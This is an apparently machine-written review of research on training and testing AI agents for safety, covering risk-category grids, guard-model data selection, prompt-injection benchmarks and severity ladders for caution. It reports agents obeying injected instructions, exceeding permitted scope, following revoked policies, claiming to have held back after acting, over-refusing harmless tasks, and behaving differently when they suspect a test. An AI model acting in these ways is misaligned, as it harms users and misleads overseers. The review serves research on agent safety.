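Within each model, protection against malicious users and against both kinds of injection moved in the same direction. Separate skills would be more likely to improve at different rates or move in opposite directions. But a change in willingness to act would also make the measures move together, even if the agent had learned no general check. Phi-4 started out refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training made it more willing to act, and it then did more of everything, including what attackers wanted.

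The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the best evidence that one habit can protect against more than one risk source. The model refused hardly any more harmless tasks than before training, did better on the ones it accepted, and was safer on all three measures. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the explicit check but kept the refusal option, its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 59% and the success rate of direct injections rose from 42% to 49%, so the check helped against both harmful tasks and injections.

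The experiment doesn't test transfer between sources, because Agent-SafetyBench contains malicious requests, planted instructions and honest tasks that an agent can do safely or unsafely. The model may have learned to handle each one separately. Agarwal and colleagues could test for transfer to planted instructions by training on the same benchmark without them.

GPT-4o also received the check and the refusal option without any training. Its harm score on malicious tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and the success rate of indirect injections fell from 67% to 27%. One general instruction clearly helped against both, though the comparison overstates the benefit because the original setup had no refusal option. GPT-4o also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks.

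In the test of indirect injections, GPT-4o refused 63% of the time, which the benchmark counts as good. But if an agent refused in the case of the morning's email, the user would get no summary. A shared check could therefore help an agent notice several dangers, but the agent would still need examples from each source to learn how to respond. The designer can test for this by scoring, in each run, whether the agent noticed the danger and whether it then did the right thing for that cell. If noticing carries over but the response doesn't, she can write fewer examples for the row but still needs some.

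### Honest requests and agent error

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent only on malicious users and planted instructions and then tested it on benign requests executed unsafely or on agent error. These are the two problems the office manager would meet most often, since most of her requests are honest and most of her email is harmless.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a test of desktop agents in which the user's instruction is harmless and the danger emerges during the work. It compares these tasks with openly malicious instructions and describes safety alignment as concentrated in an agent's early steps. If so, training an agent to refuse malicious instructions may do little to protect against dangers that emerge later. An agent that decides at the start whether a request is acceptable will accept the brochure request and may not reconsider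 when it finds the customer file in the folder.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses OS-BLIND to test trained agents. The training set combines ordinary tasks with 81 refusals and 460 trajectories in which the agent noticed a hazard and still finished the job safely. Because the agent is trained on all of these together, a good score doesn't reveal whether the refusals helped with honest requests. Training a second version without the 460 trajectories would answer that. An agent can also score well on OS-BLIND without finishing the task, because the score measures only whether it avoided the harm.

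The nearest evidence on the agent's own inclinations comes from *The Missing Half* (2026), which studies risky behaviour by models during training rather than jailbreaks by users. Training on refusals clearly reduced this behaviour in two Qwen3 models but hardly changed it in Llama-3.1-8B. Training the Llama model on harmful examples slightly lowered its risk score, which suggests that the test measures something largely unrelated to refusing bad requests. The study also covers only risky choices, not slips such as a wrong address.

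Training on the other risk sources probably protects least against slips. Malicious requests and planted instructions both contain something unusual, and an agent can learn to check its actions when it sees something unusual. The request to send Priya the file contains nothing unusual, so an agent would avoid the mistake only if it had learned to check the address every time, including in ordinary runs where the address is correct.

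A designer could use data she already has to test whether training on the other risk sources protects against agent errors. She would train one version of the agent on all the examples and another without the agent-error examples, then give both the same ordinary tasks and count mistakes. Operator's error rate without safeguards was 13 in 100. If the agent-error examples halved a rate like that, she would need about 320 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

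## Dividing the training data among combinations

Protection against one risk source carries over only partly to the others, so the designer needs examples from most rows of her grid. She must also decide how many examples each cell gets and which to discard. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes the Shanghai team's procedure, from the first draw of labels to the finished training set.

### From three labels to a training example

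Here is the procedure applied to the office assistant.

1. A program draws one source, one failure and one harm, for example corrupted tool feedback, failure to validate a tool's output and financial harm. It also draws a set of tools the agent could use.
2. A language model plans a task and marks the step where the danger enters. The manager will ask the assistant to pay a supplier, and the lookup tool will return a stranger's bank account.
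3. Other model calls write the run twice from the same plan. In the unsafe version, the assistant pays the stranger. In the safe version, it sees that the account differs from the one on earlier invoices and asks the manager.
4. A program and then a language model check both runs, which removes some of the incoherent combinations that independent draws produce.
5. The team indexes every example by its three labels, so it can count single categories as well as full combinations.
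6. The team thins out categories that have too many examples and keeps rare ones if the trajectory clearly supports their labels.

The resulting pool uses 5,973 tools and includes all 15 sources, 21 failures and 11 harms in the extended classification, but we can't infer from this how many of the 3,465 possible combinations of source, failure and harm it contains.

The team calls the last step soft balancing because it doesn't force every cell to the same size. This makes sense, since equal cells would require filling the rare ones with weak or repetitive stories. *AgentDoG* also deliberately kept some rare combinations because they could do a lot of damage in real use.

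Other developers balance only the totals. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to judge both single steps and whole trajectories, takes 7,000 examples from a pool of 10,815. They are split evenly between safe and unsafe, and between single steps and whole trajectories. A set could meet both targets even if nearly all its examples of malicious tools were unsafe. *DT-Guard* (2026), a guard for text, limits the number of examples of the most common risk types and keeps those of rare ones. It also devotes about 5.5% of its 811,897 examples to borderline cases. An agent designer could do the same for requests like the one about the two Danas, where the agent should ask a question.

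### Why each scenario has two versions

If every bank transfer in the training data were unsafe, a guard model could learn that transfers are dangerous and score well without looking at what the agent did. Pairs of safe and unsafe examples prevent this because both examples have the same task and tools, and only the agent's conduct differs.

This works only if the safe version keeps the trap, which the *ATBench* generator sometimes removes. If it removes the trap often, a guard can learn to call every run with a planted instruction unsafe, even when the agent correctly ignored the instruction. The designer should separate the safe versions with the trap from those without it, and keep mostly those with it.

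A pair still counts as one scenario, so a cell with 20 pairs has 20 scenarios.

### Selecting 1,000 examples for a guard model

The Shanghai team gave every example in the pool an influence score and trained its guard model on the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. To calculate the scores, it first wrote a small set of target prompts, each with a good answer that identifies the risk and a bad one that misses it. It then calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to make the good answers more likely, and how training on each example in the pool would change them. An example's score is high if the two changes point the same way. In a model with only two parameters, the wanted change might be (2, 1). An example that would cause the change (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, while one that would cause (−1, 1) scores −1.

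The method comes from *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds a weight for each target prompt. The weight is π = p₊ / (p₊ + p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities for the good and the bad answer, adjusted for length. If the model already favours the good answer nine to one, the weight is 0.9. The reasoning is that a few examples can strengthen a behaviour the model nearly has more easily than one it lacks. *PRISM* proves that the highest-scoring examples produce the largest immediate gain on the weighted targets, as long as the training changes the model only slightly. Training Qwen3-8B on a selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 general examples gave better results than training it on a random 5% on four of five measures, and slightly worse results on a test of general knowledge.

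In a grid, the weighting can favour combinations the model already handles well over those it handles badly. Many models recognise malicious users well but malicious tools badly, so prompts about malicious tools would get low weights and have less influence on which examples are selected. A prompt the model handles badly can also call for a larger adjustment, which offsets some of this effect. The method also scores each example separately, so ten near-copies of a good example would all score highly. The team balanced the pool before selecting the 1,000 examples, so the selection may have undone some of the balancing.

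Even if all 1,000 examples were unsafe and each had a different combination, they would cover only 29% of the 3,465 combinations. The guard still did well, possibly because it doesn't need training examples of every combination. It labels the source, the failure and the harm separately, and 1,000 examples spread evenly over the 21 failures would include about 48 of each. A designer who also wants to cover the combinations could rank the examples by influence within each one and keep the top few.

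#### A test with 2,000 generated trajectories

*ATBench* tested whether its generated data are useful for training by training Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 newly generated trajectories. The model's accuracy on R-Judge, a set of 564 records from real agents, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, or about 37 more correct verdicts. On *ATBench* itself, the share of sources it named correctly rose from 6.6% to 32.2%, of harms from 8.2% to 31.5%, and of failures from 3.0% to 12.3%.

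The R-Judge result is more important because those records didn't come from the generator, so the model can't have gained by learning the generator's quirks. But this experiment trained a judge that reads finished records, so it didn't test whether an agent trained on the same data would act more safely.

The 4-billion-parameter guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* started from the same model and reached 92.2% on R-Judge with about half as many examples. Better selection may explain some of the difference, but its examples also included step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-5.4.

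### Training an agent on filtered data

To train agents, the team used many more examples. It started with harmless runs, placed a risk in the tool description, the user's request, a tool call or a tool's result, and had a language model write a safe continuation. This produced 32,787 pairs. The AgentDoG 1.5 guard then checked that the agent in the safe version of each pair had recognised the danger, made no unsafe tool call and finished the legitimate part of the task where possible. This left 28,705 trajectories (88%), an average of about eight for each of the 3,465 cells.

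The filter probably let some bad examples through and removed some good ones, since even the best version of the guard gets about 22% of the verdicts on *ATBench* wrong.

To keep the agent from learning to refuse everything, the team added 50,000 ordinary runs from three public collections. It trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the ordinary runs alone, a second on those runs plus unfiltered safety data, and a third on those runs plus filtered safety data. It also trained the original model and the third copy by reinforcement learning (RL). The table shows the results in percent. AgentDyn is a test with longer tasks, such as shopping and managing code projects.

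| Measure | Original model | Ordinary runs only | Plus unfiltered safety data | Plus filtered safety data | RL only | Filtered data, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is safer) | 57.5 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| AgentHarm, harmful requests refused | 28.4 | 27.8 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe runs | 34.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
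| Agent Security Bench, successful attacks | 90.4 | 85.2 | 34.7 | 23.8 | 65.0 | 46.8 |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 77.2 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 53.0 |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 49.4 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 19.4 | 22.8 |
| BFCL, correct tool calls | 76.0 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 81.3 |

Although the agent trained on filtered data had 4,082 fewer safety examples than the one trained on unfiltered data, it refused more harmful requests, resisted more attacks on Agent Security Bench and wrote more correct tool calls.

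Not all of the gains came from the safety examples, though. On Agent-SafetyBench, training on ordinary runs alone raised the share of safe runs by 15 points, and adding the unfiltered safety data raised it no further. The agent may have become better at using tools, or it may have done less.

Training made the agent much less useful. On AgentDojo, the share of completed tasks fell by more than half after training on the ordinary runs, before any safety training. On AgentDyn, the safety data lowered the share further, from 25.0% to 6.1%. Only 1.0% of AgentDyn's attacks succeeded against the filtered version, but an agent that completes so few tasks is also unlikely to complete an attacker's. BFCL doesn't detect this loss because writing the right tool call is only part of finishing a job.

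#### What reinforcement learning added

For reinforcement learning, the team built 15,222 tasks in small simulated environments and grouped them in threes. Each group has a clean task, a version of that task with an injected instruction, and a malicious request. If all the groups are complete, each kind gets a third of the training. Neither this mixture nor the reward rule has a separate category for benign requests that contain a hazard, or for ordinary tasks on which agents tend to make mistakes.

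Reinforcement learning after training on the filtered data restored some usefulness. The agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, up from 42.5%, and 22.8% of AgentDyn's, up from 6.1%. But the success rate of attacks in Agent Security Bench rose from 23.8% to 46.8%. The reward may be partly responsible, since it gives an agent half the points for finishing the user's task even if it also obeys the injected instruction.

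*AgentDoG 1.5* concludes that the combination improves safety while "guaranteeing general task utility". The utility claim holds for BFCL and for AgentHarm's harmless tasks, but on AgentDyn the agent completes fewer than half as many tasks as the original model. The results may also slightly overstate the agent's performance, because the team saved the model every 50 training steps and reported the best saved version, which may have done well on the tests partly by chance.

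### Four ways to share 1,000 examples

Soft balancing doesn't determine how many examples each cell should get. Suppose the designer can produce 1,000 examples for the 12 cells of the office grid. She could give every cell the same number, or divide the examples according to how often each situation arises, the expected loss, or the agent's measured failure rate. All the numbers below are invented. The loss is an average that accounts for failures somebody catches in time. For agent error, the first column counts ordinary tasks in which a mistake could cause the cell's kind of harm.

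| Cell | Per 10,000 tasks | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Equal | By frequency | By expected loss | By failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user, privacy | 5 | 6% | $20,000 | 83 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Malicious user, financial | 5 | 4% | $5,000 | 83 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Malicious user, destruction | 5 | 4% | $20,000 | 83 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Benign request, privacy | 100 | 20% | $500 | 83 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
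| Benign request, financial | 200 | 15% | $200 | 83 | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| Benign request, destruction | 50 | 20% | $1,500 | 83 | 10 | 150 | 200 |
| Injected instruction, privacy | 20 | 12% | $15,000 | 83 | 4 | 360 | 120 |
| Injected instruction, financial | 10 | 10% | $10,000 | 83 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected instruction, destruction | 5 | 8% | $10,000 | 83 | 1 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent error, privacy | 2,500 | 0.5% | $400 | 83 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
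| Agent error, financial | 1,500 | 0.3% | $400 | 83 | 300 | 18 | 3 |
| Agent error, destruction | 600 | 0.2% | $1,000 | 83 | 120 | 12 | 2 |

(Four of the equal cells would get an 84th example.)

The equal rule leaves no combination short of examples, but it gives the rare sham invoice as many as the planted request for the customer file, even though the planted request costs 36 times as much overall.

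Dividing the examples by frequency gives 920 to ordinary tasks, three to malicious users and seven to injected instructions. If each cell needs at least 20 examples, seven cells fall short. This mixture is close to training on ordinary work alone, and Hahm and colleagues found that such training made the agents they studied more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

The expected-loss rule gives too little training data to three cells: fraud by a malicious user, the agent's own financial errors, and its deletion errors. More than a third of the data goes to a single cell, so a wrong guess about the price of a stolen customer file would distort the whole mixture. Attack frequencies are also unreliable, because attackers look for whichever cell is weakest.

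The failure-rate rule gives agent error only 1% of the examples, although such errors make up 22% of all the agent's failures. The agent rarely makes an error on any one ordinary task, but there are so many of these tasks that the errors add up.

#### How fast examples help

None of these rules accounts for how much the agent learns from each example. Suppose examples in one cell don't help the others, and every h examples in a cell halve the agent's failure rate there, so the rate after n examples is f × 2^(−n/h). Without training, failures in the invented cells would cost $100,000 per 10,000 tasks. The next table shows how much of that cost would remain after training.

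| Rule | Cells with fewer than 20 examples | Loss left if h = 50 | Loss left if h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | $31,500 | $5,600 |
| By frequency | 7 | $82,900 | $72,300 |
| By expected loss | 3 | $22,700 | $7,600 |
| By failure rate | 3 | $26,000 | $10,100 |
| 20 per cell, the rest by expected loss | 0 | $21,900 | $5,500 |

Dividing the examples by expected loss works better than equal shares if the agent learns slowly, but worse if it learns quickly. A fast learner needs only 83 examples to fix a cell with high expected loss, so the other 277 in the largest cell are mostly wasted. Giving each cell 20 examples first and dividing the other 760 by expected loss is a sensible default, because it is the best or nearly the best choice in both cases. The designer can estimate h by training on 20, 40 and 80 examples from one cell and measuring the failure rate each time, though h may differ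 between cells.

#### A guard that trains on its failures

Some developers already use measured failures to choose data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers update as new threats appear. For each update, they keep every new record that is hard for the current version and only some of the easy ones. When updated with 2,740 of 4,000 new records about gambling, the guard reached an F1 of 98.6%, compared with 97.3% with all 4,000. For role-play, it reached 98.4% with 2,235 of 4,000 records and 98.5% with all of them.

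Before the updates, the guard caught only 43% of the harmful gambling records and wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless role-play ones. A designer who measures an agent's failures should count both harmful actions and needless refusals, or the mixture will only make the agent more cautious. She should also read a sample of the hard examples, because a model can appear to fail when an example's label is wrong.

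### Whether a balanced grid is better

No published study appears to have compared agents trained on balanced and unbalanced grids of the same size. *AgentDoG 1.5* compares no safety data, unfiltered data and filtered data. These versions differ in how much data they have and how clean it is, so the comparison doesn't show what soft balancing added. The *ATBench* experiment compares 2,000 trajectories with none. These results don't show how much of any gain comes from covering more combinations, because more or cleaner data could also explain it.

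The closest test of balance involves a much simpler system. In *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted Korean questions to a medical chatbot into 21 classes. They trained five small language models on 10,500 questions, once with 500 from each class and once with the skewed proportions of the full dataset. They expected the balanced set to do better, but accuracy and F1 were about the same. The skewed set did consistently better on a third measure, how well a model ranks the likely answers. Doubling the skewed set to 21,000 questions clearly improved every measure.

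Seo and colleagues' models only sort questions along one axis and take no actions, so the result may not hold for agents. It still suggests that discarding good examples just to make the cells equal may lose more than it gains.

In another experiment, Seo and colleagues trained the models with either 100 or 900 toxic questions, plus 100 questions from each of the other 20 classes. With 900, all five models recognised toxic questions better, but their accuracy on the other classes fell, for one model from 83% to 70%. Seo and colleagues attribute this drop to the labels, because they had divided the 900 questions into nine subtypes. The larger number of toxic questions could explain it equally well. If agents react in the same way, 360 examples of planted requests for files might make an assistant suspicious of ordinary email.

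To test this directly for agents, a designer could draw three training sets of 5,000 examples from one filtered pool and add the same ordinary runs to each. The first set would spread its examples over as many combinations as possible. The second would cover all 47 categories of source, failure and harm with only a few combinations (21 are enough). The third would keep the pool's own proportions. The designer would then train an agent on each set and measure failures and completed tasks separately for each combination, including those missing from the second set. If the first agent did better than the second on the missing combinations, covering many combinations would be worth the extra work. If the two did equally well, covering each category would be enough, and the designer could write far fewer scenarios.

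## Testing whether agents grow more careful as the stakes rise

An agent can do well in every cell of the grid and still have learned to ask at the wrong times. If most of its training examples of asking involved deletions, it might ask before deleting an empty file but pay a $50,000 invoice without asking. Under the rule for when to ask, caution should increase with the possible loss, so a designer should check whether the agent's caution does.

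She can test this with a severity ladder, which is a set of versions of one task that all involve the same type of harm and differ only in what is at stake. Suppose the office manager writes "Please delete Harbour, I think we're done with it", and the assistant looks Harbour up on the firm's drive.

| Step | What Harbour is | In use | Shared with | Other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A draft file | No | 0 people | 1 |
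| 2 | A live file | Yes | 0 people | 1 |
| 3 | A shared folder | Yes | 14 people | 1 |
| 4 | The only backup of the client records | Yes | 14 people | 0 |

Each step changes one field in the record, but some steps also change other things. The manager is more likely to be wrong about a file that is in use, so step 2 raises the chance of a mistake as well as the loss. Step 3 adds people whose consent she can't give. A series of payments avoids both problems. Each payment goes to the same doubtful bank account, and the amount rises from $50 to $500, $5,000 and $50,000 of the firm's money.

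### What has to stay the same

The stakes should appear as plain facts in the same place in every version. If the backup's record reads "CRITICAL: DO NOT DELETE", an agent that reacts to capital letters will seem to understand backups. A useful control pairs alarming words with low stakes, such as an old file called "urgent-critical-final" that has three other copies. An agent that stops before deleting that file but deletes the plainly labelled backup is responding to the words rather than the stakes.

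The way a record presents information also affects whether an agent acts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. They focused on 18 agents that reliably acted when only one record matched. With two matches, these agents went ahead in 65% of runs if the search showed one reservation and gave a total of two, but in only 24% if it listed both, although the facts and the stakes were the same. If the shared folder's record names all 14 colleagues and the draft's record gives only a number, the names alone could make the agent stop.

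Task length should also stay fixed, because an agent that has to open four folders to reach the backup has four more chances to stop or lose track of the request. Robotics researchers have the same problem when they study irreversible mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with a reversible one that has the same layout. In both, an obstacle pulls a moving point inwards, but in the reversible task the pull is weak enough to escape. An equivalent office test would use the same folder on the same drive, with version history switched on or off.

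### Reading the ladder

Suppose the designer writes 50 tasks like the Harbour one, makes all four versions of each, and runs every version twice. She counts how often the assistant asks or refuses instead of going ahead. The rates here are invented.

| Step | Asked or refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft file | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Live file | 15% | 8% to 27% |
| Shared folder | 40% | 28% to 54% |
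| Only backup | 80% | 67% to 89% |

The intervals treat the two runs of a task as one observation, since they will often agree. To fit a straight line, number the steps 1 to 4 and weight each rate by its distance from the middle, 2.5:

slope = (−1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 40 + 1.5 × 80) / 5 = 23.5

The assistant holds back 23.5 percentage points more often with each step, give or take about 4.5 points. Using the same tasks at every step usually makes this margin a little smaller.

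The line fits poorly at the bottom, where it predicts a rate of 1% when the actual rate was 10%. A common alternative is to fit the odds, the ratio of runs in which the assistant held back to runs in which it didn't. In that fit, each step multiplies the odds by about 3.7 (95% interval 2.5 to 5.3). Neither figure shows which steps account for the change. The difference between the draft and the live file could easily be chance, but the jumps to the shared folder and to the backup are too large to be easily explained by chance.

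A slope near zero can come from an agent that is cautious about everything, with rates such as 82%, 78%, 84% and 80%, or from one that is cautious about almost nothing, with rates such as 6%, 10%, 8% and 8%. The designer therefore needs the average rate as well as the slope. If she had tested only the backup, she would have given the first agent the same score as the assistant with the real gradient. With 50 tasks per step, she should also be wary of any slope below about 6 points, because an agent whose caution doesn't change with the stakes could produce one by chance.

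All three patterns occur in practice. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how often people and models choose the option that favours somebody's autonomy at low and high stakes. People chose it 54% of the time at low stakes and 46% at high stakes. An older ChatGPT model's rate fell much more steeply, by 37 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose it in about 80 trials at either level, and Grok 4 chose it about equally often at both (40.5% at high stakes). These are choices in written scenarios, so they don't show how the same models would behave with tools.

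A rate that stays high or low throughout may also mean that the test covers too narrow a range of stakes. If an agent asks about the draft 82% of the time, the designer can add a case with lower stakes, such as an empty file. If the agent still asks, its caution has little to do with the stakes.

She should fit a separate slope for each type of harm, because an average over all types could hide an agent that is careful with patients but not with contracts. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports how much models' appropriateness scores changed between low and high stakes in 144 combinations of model, field and value. The median change was close to zero, but in 38 combinations the score rose by more than 20 points. Llama 3.1 70B's score for honesty in medicine rose from 8.8 to 100.

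A steep slope isn't enough by itself, because the assistant in the example still deletes the only backup without asking in 20% of runs, and the true rate could be as high as 33%. The designer should also record questions and refusals separately, because asking the manager is enough for her own draft but not for a folder that 14 people use.

### Tests that change only the stakes

The closest published test on agents that act is UnderSpecBench, which Serdar and Mertayak compared with their own benchmark. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 69 tasks for coding agents, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction states the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The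 potential damage has two levels. At the low level the operation takes place in a contained setting, and at the high level it takes place on a shared or production system where nobody could undo a mistake.

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs at low stakes and 64.0% at high stakes. Among the five combinations of model and software, the largest drop was five points, and one combination acted slightly more often when the stakes were high. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 42.0% of runs at low stakes and 47.1% at high stakes, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat, although it is a small rise toward more caution. Agents asked much more often when the instruction left the target unclear. In Ji and colleagues' view, an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask about, whereas a larger blast radius makes the action more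 dangerous but leaves no fact missing.

This is decent evidence that the stakes hardly mattered to these agents, but the test may understate their sensitivity. Ji and colleagues note that they varied the stakes across only two levels, which is a weaker manipulation than the four levels they used for the other two factors. They also changed only the instruction, so an agent that inspected the files would have found the same environment at both levels. The vaguer versions of the instruction contain production-like cues even when the stakes are supposed to be low, which blurs the contrast. The models were Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, none of them a current flagship.

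The agents also overstepped most on tasks where mistakes spread furthest. They exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 37.6% elsewhere. The tasks differ, so difficulty could explain the gap. Ji and colleagues recommend training agents to ask when the target or scope is unclear and to act when it isn't, with a higher bar for acting without asking when an operation is irreversible or affects a whole system. For the office assistant, that would mean writing training examples at several levels of stakes instead of only the highest.

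Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether reversibility affects how 13 older agents act. In their main experiment, the agent's action, such as cancelling a reservation, was irreversible. In the other version, they described the action as reversible in the tool's description and also gave the agent a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had held back in the main experiment acted more often in this version, so they did respond to whether they could undo a mistake.

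That is sensible if the agent then tells the user about the doubt, because the user can still ask for the old reservation back. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A ladder that includes reversible steps should therefore also record whether the agent told the user what it had assumed.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series of rising stakes, and it uses bets. It offered models a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble with even odds of winning half or one and a half times a stated sum. It raised that sum from $10 to $10 million and found the sure amount that each model valued the same as the gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that amount was about 5% below the gamble's average value at $10 and roughly 15%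 below it at $10 million, or about $8.5 million. The gap grew from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the average value throughout.

Only the amount changed, so the four models' gradients are real responses to it. But Mikaelson and colleagues point out that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. A model also loses nothing by turning down a gamble, whereas an assistant that stops to ask leaves the job unfinished. They also found that the beneficiary matters. In a similar gamble with an average payout of 10 tokens, Claude Opus 5 settled for about 9 tokens when playing for itself and about 8 when playing for a person. If a ladder moves from the user's own file to a shared folder, this effect could look like a response to severity.

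No published test appears to have put an agent with tools through three or more levels of stakes while keeping the task and type of harm the same. It is therefore unclear whether agents' caution rises smoothly or jumps at some point, and whether they respond to the amount at stake, the number of people affected or the chance of undoing the action. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether training on examples from several levels makes agents gradually more careful as the stakes rise.

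### Tests that compare different tasks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should act in one task and refuse or ask in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

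Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the cases that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

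GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to send a bank transfer of $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In another case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made transfers of $500 after noting that the tool for verifying them was missing. GPT-5.1 made both mistakes, but the two tasks gave different reasons to stop, so these cases can't show that the amount has no effect on its behavior.

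The benchmark as a whole has the same limitation, because its pairs differ in whether the agent should act and it has no series of versions with rising stakes. The closest of its eight categories is "High Stakes", where models averaged only about 36%, from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the detail that changes in these pairs is the size of the consequences, each pair tests two levels of stakes. But the category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model ran every task once, so a single model's score could be off by 15 points or more in either direction.

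Liu and colleagues also compared tasks in which the agent changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks in which it only writes a report. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of the report tasks. A wrong report is usually easier to correct than a deleted file, so one would hope that models held back more often before making changes, and by a larger margin. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence than a pair of tasks with the same request would give.

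By contrast, models tested on *ManagerBench* (2025), another benchmark for business decisions, avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more harmful, although many still did badly on the worst ones. Since the scenarios differ, the models may have found some harms easier to recognise, regardless of severity.

A study of agents' memories shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored in agents' memory an old policy that permitted a harmful action, along with the policy that replaced it. They then asked an ordinary question and let the agent choose between a safe and an unsafe action. Two of the five memory systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first. With those two systems, nine models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

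In five of the nine scenarios, the agent's instructions explicitly prohibited the unsafe action, but the models still chose it at very different rates.

| Unsafe action, despite a rule against it | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Deleting all backups after a suspected breach | 46.1% |
| Transferring more than the permitted amount | 3.9% |
| Granting access without the second login check | 0.6% |
| Deleting recent audit logs | 0% |

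Either of two differences in policy wording could have caused the high rate in the backup case, so it doesn't show that agents guard money more carefully than backups. The backup rule was the only one with an exception, for written approval from the chief information security officer, and the old backup policy was the only one that claimed precedence over other rules. Shen and colleagues think the low rates come from actions that models recognise as harmful regardless of policy. They also warn that their scenarios with and without a prohibition are "not a controlled comparison", because the situations, the available actions and the amount of distracting information all differ. The rows of this table aren't a controlled comparison either. To turn the backup case into a ladder, a designer would keep both policies word for word and change only how many other copies of the data exist.

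### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An agent might fail to grow more careful because it doesn't realise that the stakes have risen, or because it realises this and acts anyway. Tang and colleagues found that models recognised nearly every risk in a short description, and 60.3% to 88.4% of the risks, depending on the model, in the full record of a run. When the models had to continue the run themselves, they usually took the risk. More capable models did not have a consistently smaller gap between recognising a risk in a record and avoiding it.

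The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Every situation tested was risky, so a model that labelled everything dangerous would get a perfect score on both tests of recognition. A fairer test would include harmless situations, as the lower steps of a ladder do.

Part of the gap closes without any training. Across eight models, adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average share of safe continuations from 14% to 45%. Summarising the situation in general terms, then having the same model review each proposed action, raised it to 69%. Since all the cases were risky, these figures don't show how much harmless work the reviewer would block.

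More recent tests found the gap again in some models. Most of the older agents that Zhao and colleagues tested used a model that could correctly report the second reservation when asked separately, yet most of these agents still cancelled in at least a quarter of runs. When the search hinted at a second record, the newest models they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked it up every time and never cancelled. Without that hint, they cancelled in at least 93% of runs, so their caution depended on seeing a sign of trouble. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 74% of the failures where an agent should have stopped partway through a task came after a tool had already returned the reason to stop.

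The designer can add a knowledge check to her ladder. In a separate conversation, she shows the model each version of the Harbour record and asks it to rate how bad it would be to delete the item by mistake. If its ratings rise from the draft to the backup while its actions stay the same, it understands the stakes but doesn't act on them, and she should write examples in which the agent reads the record and then asks before deleting. If its ratings are flat, it may not know what "other copies: 0" implies, and examples that explain the consequence would help more.

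### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, and tests that raise the severity of a request step by step are especially prone to this problem. It is ordinary for an office manager to ask an assistant to delete a draft, but a casual request to delete the firm's only backup looks like an experiment. If suspicion makes the model more cautious, it will refuse more often at the top step for reasons unrelated to the backup, and the designer will see an increase in caution that disappears in real use.

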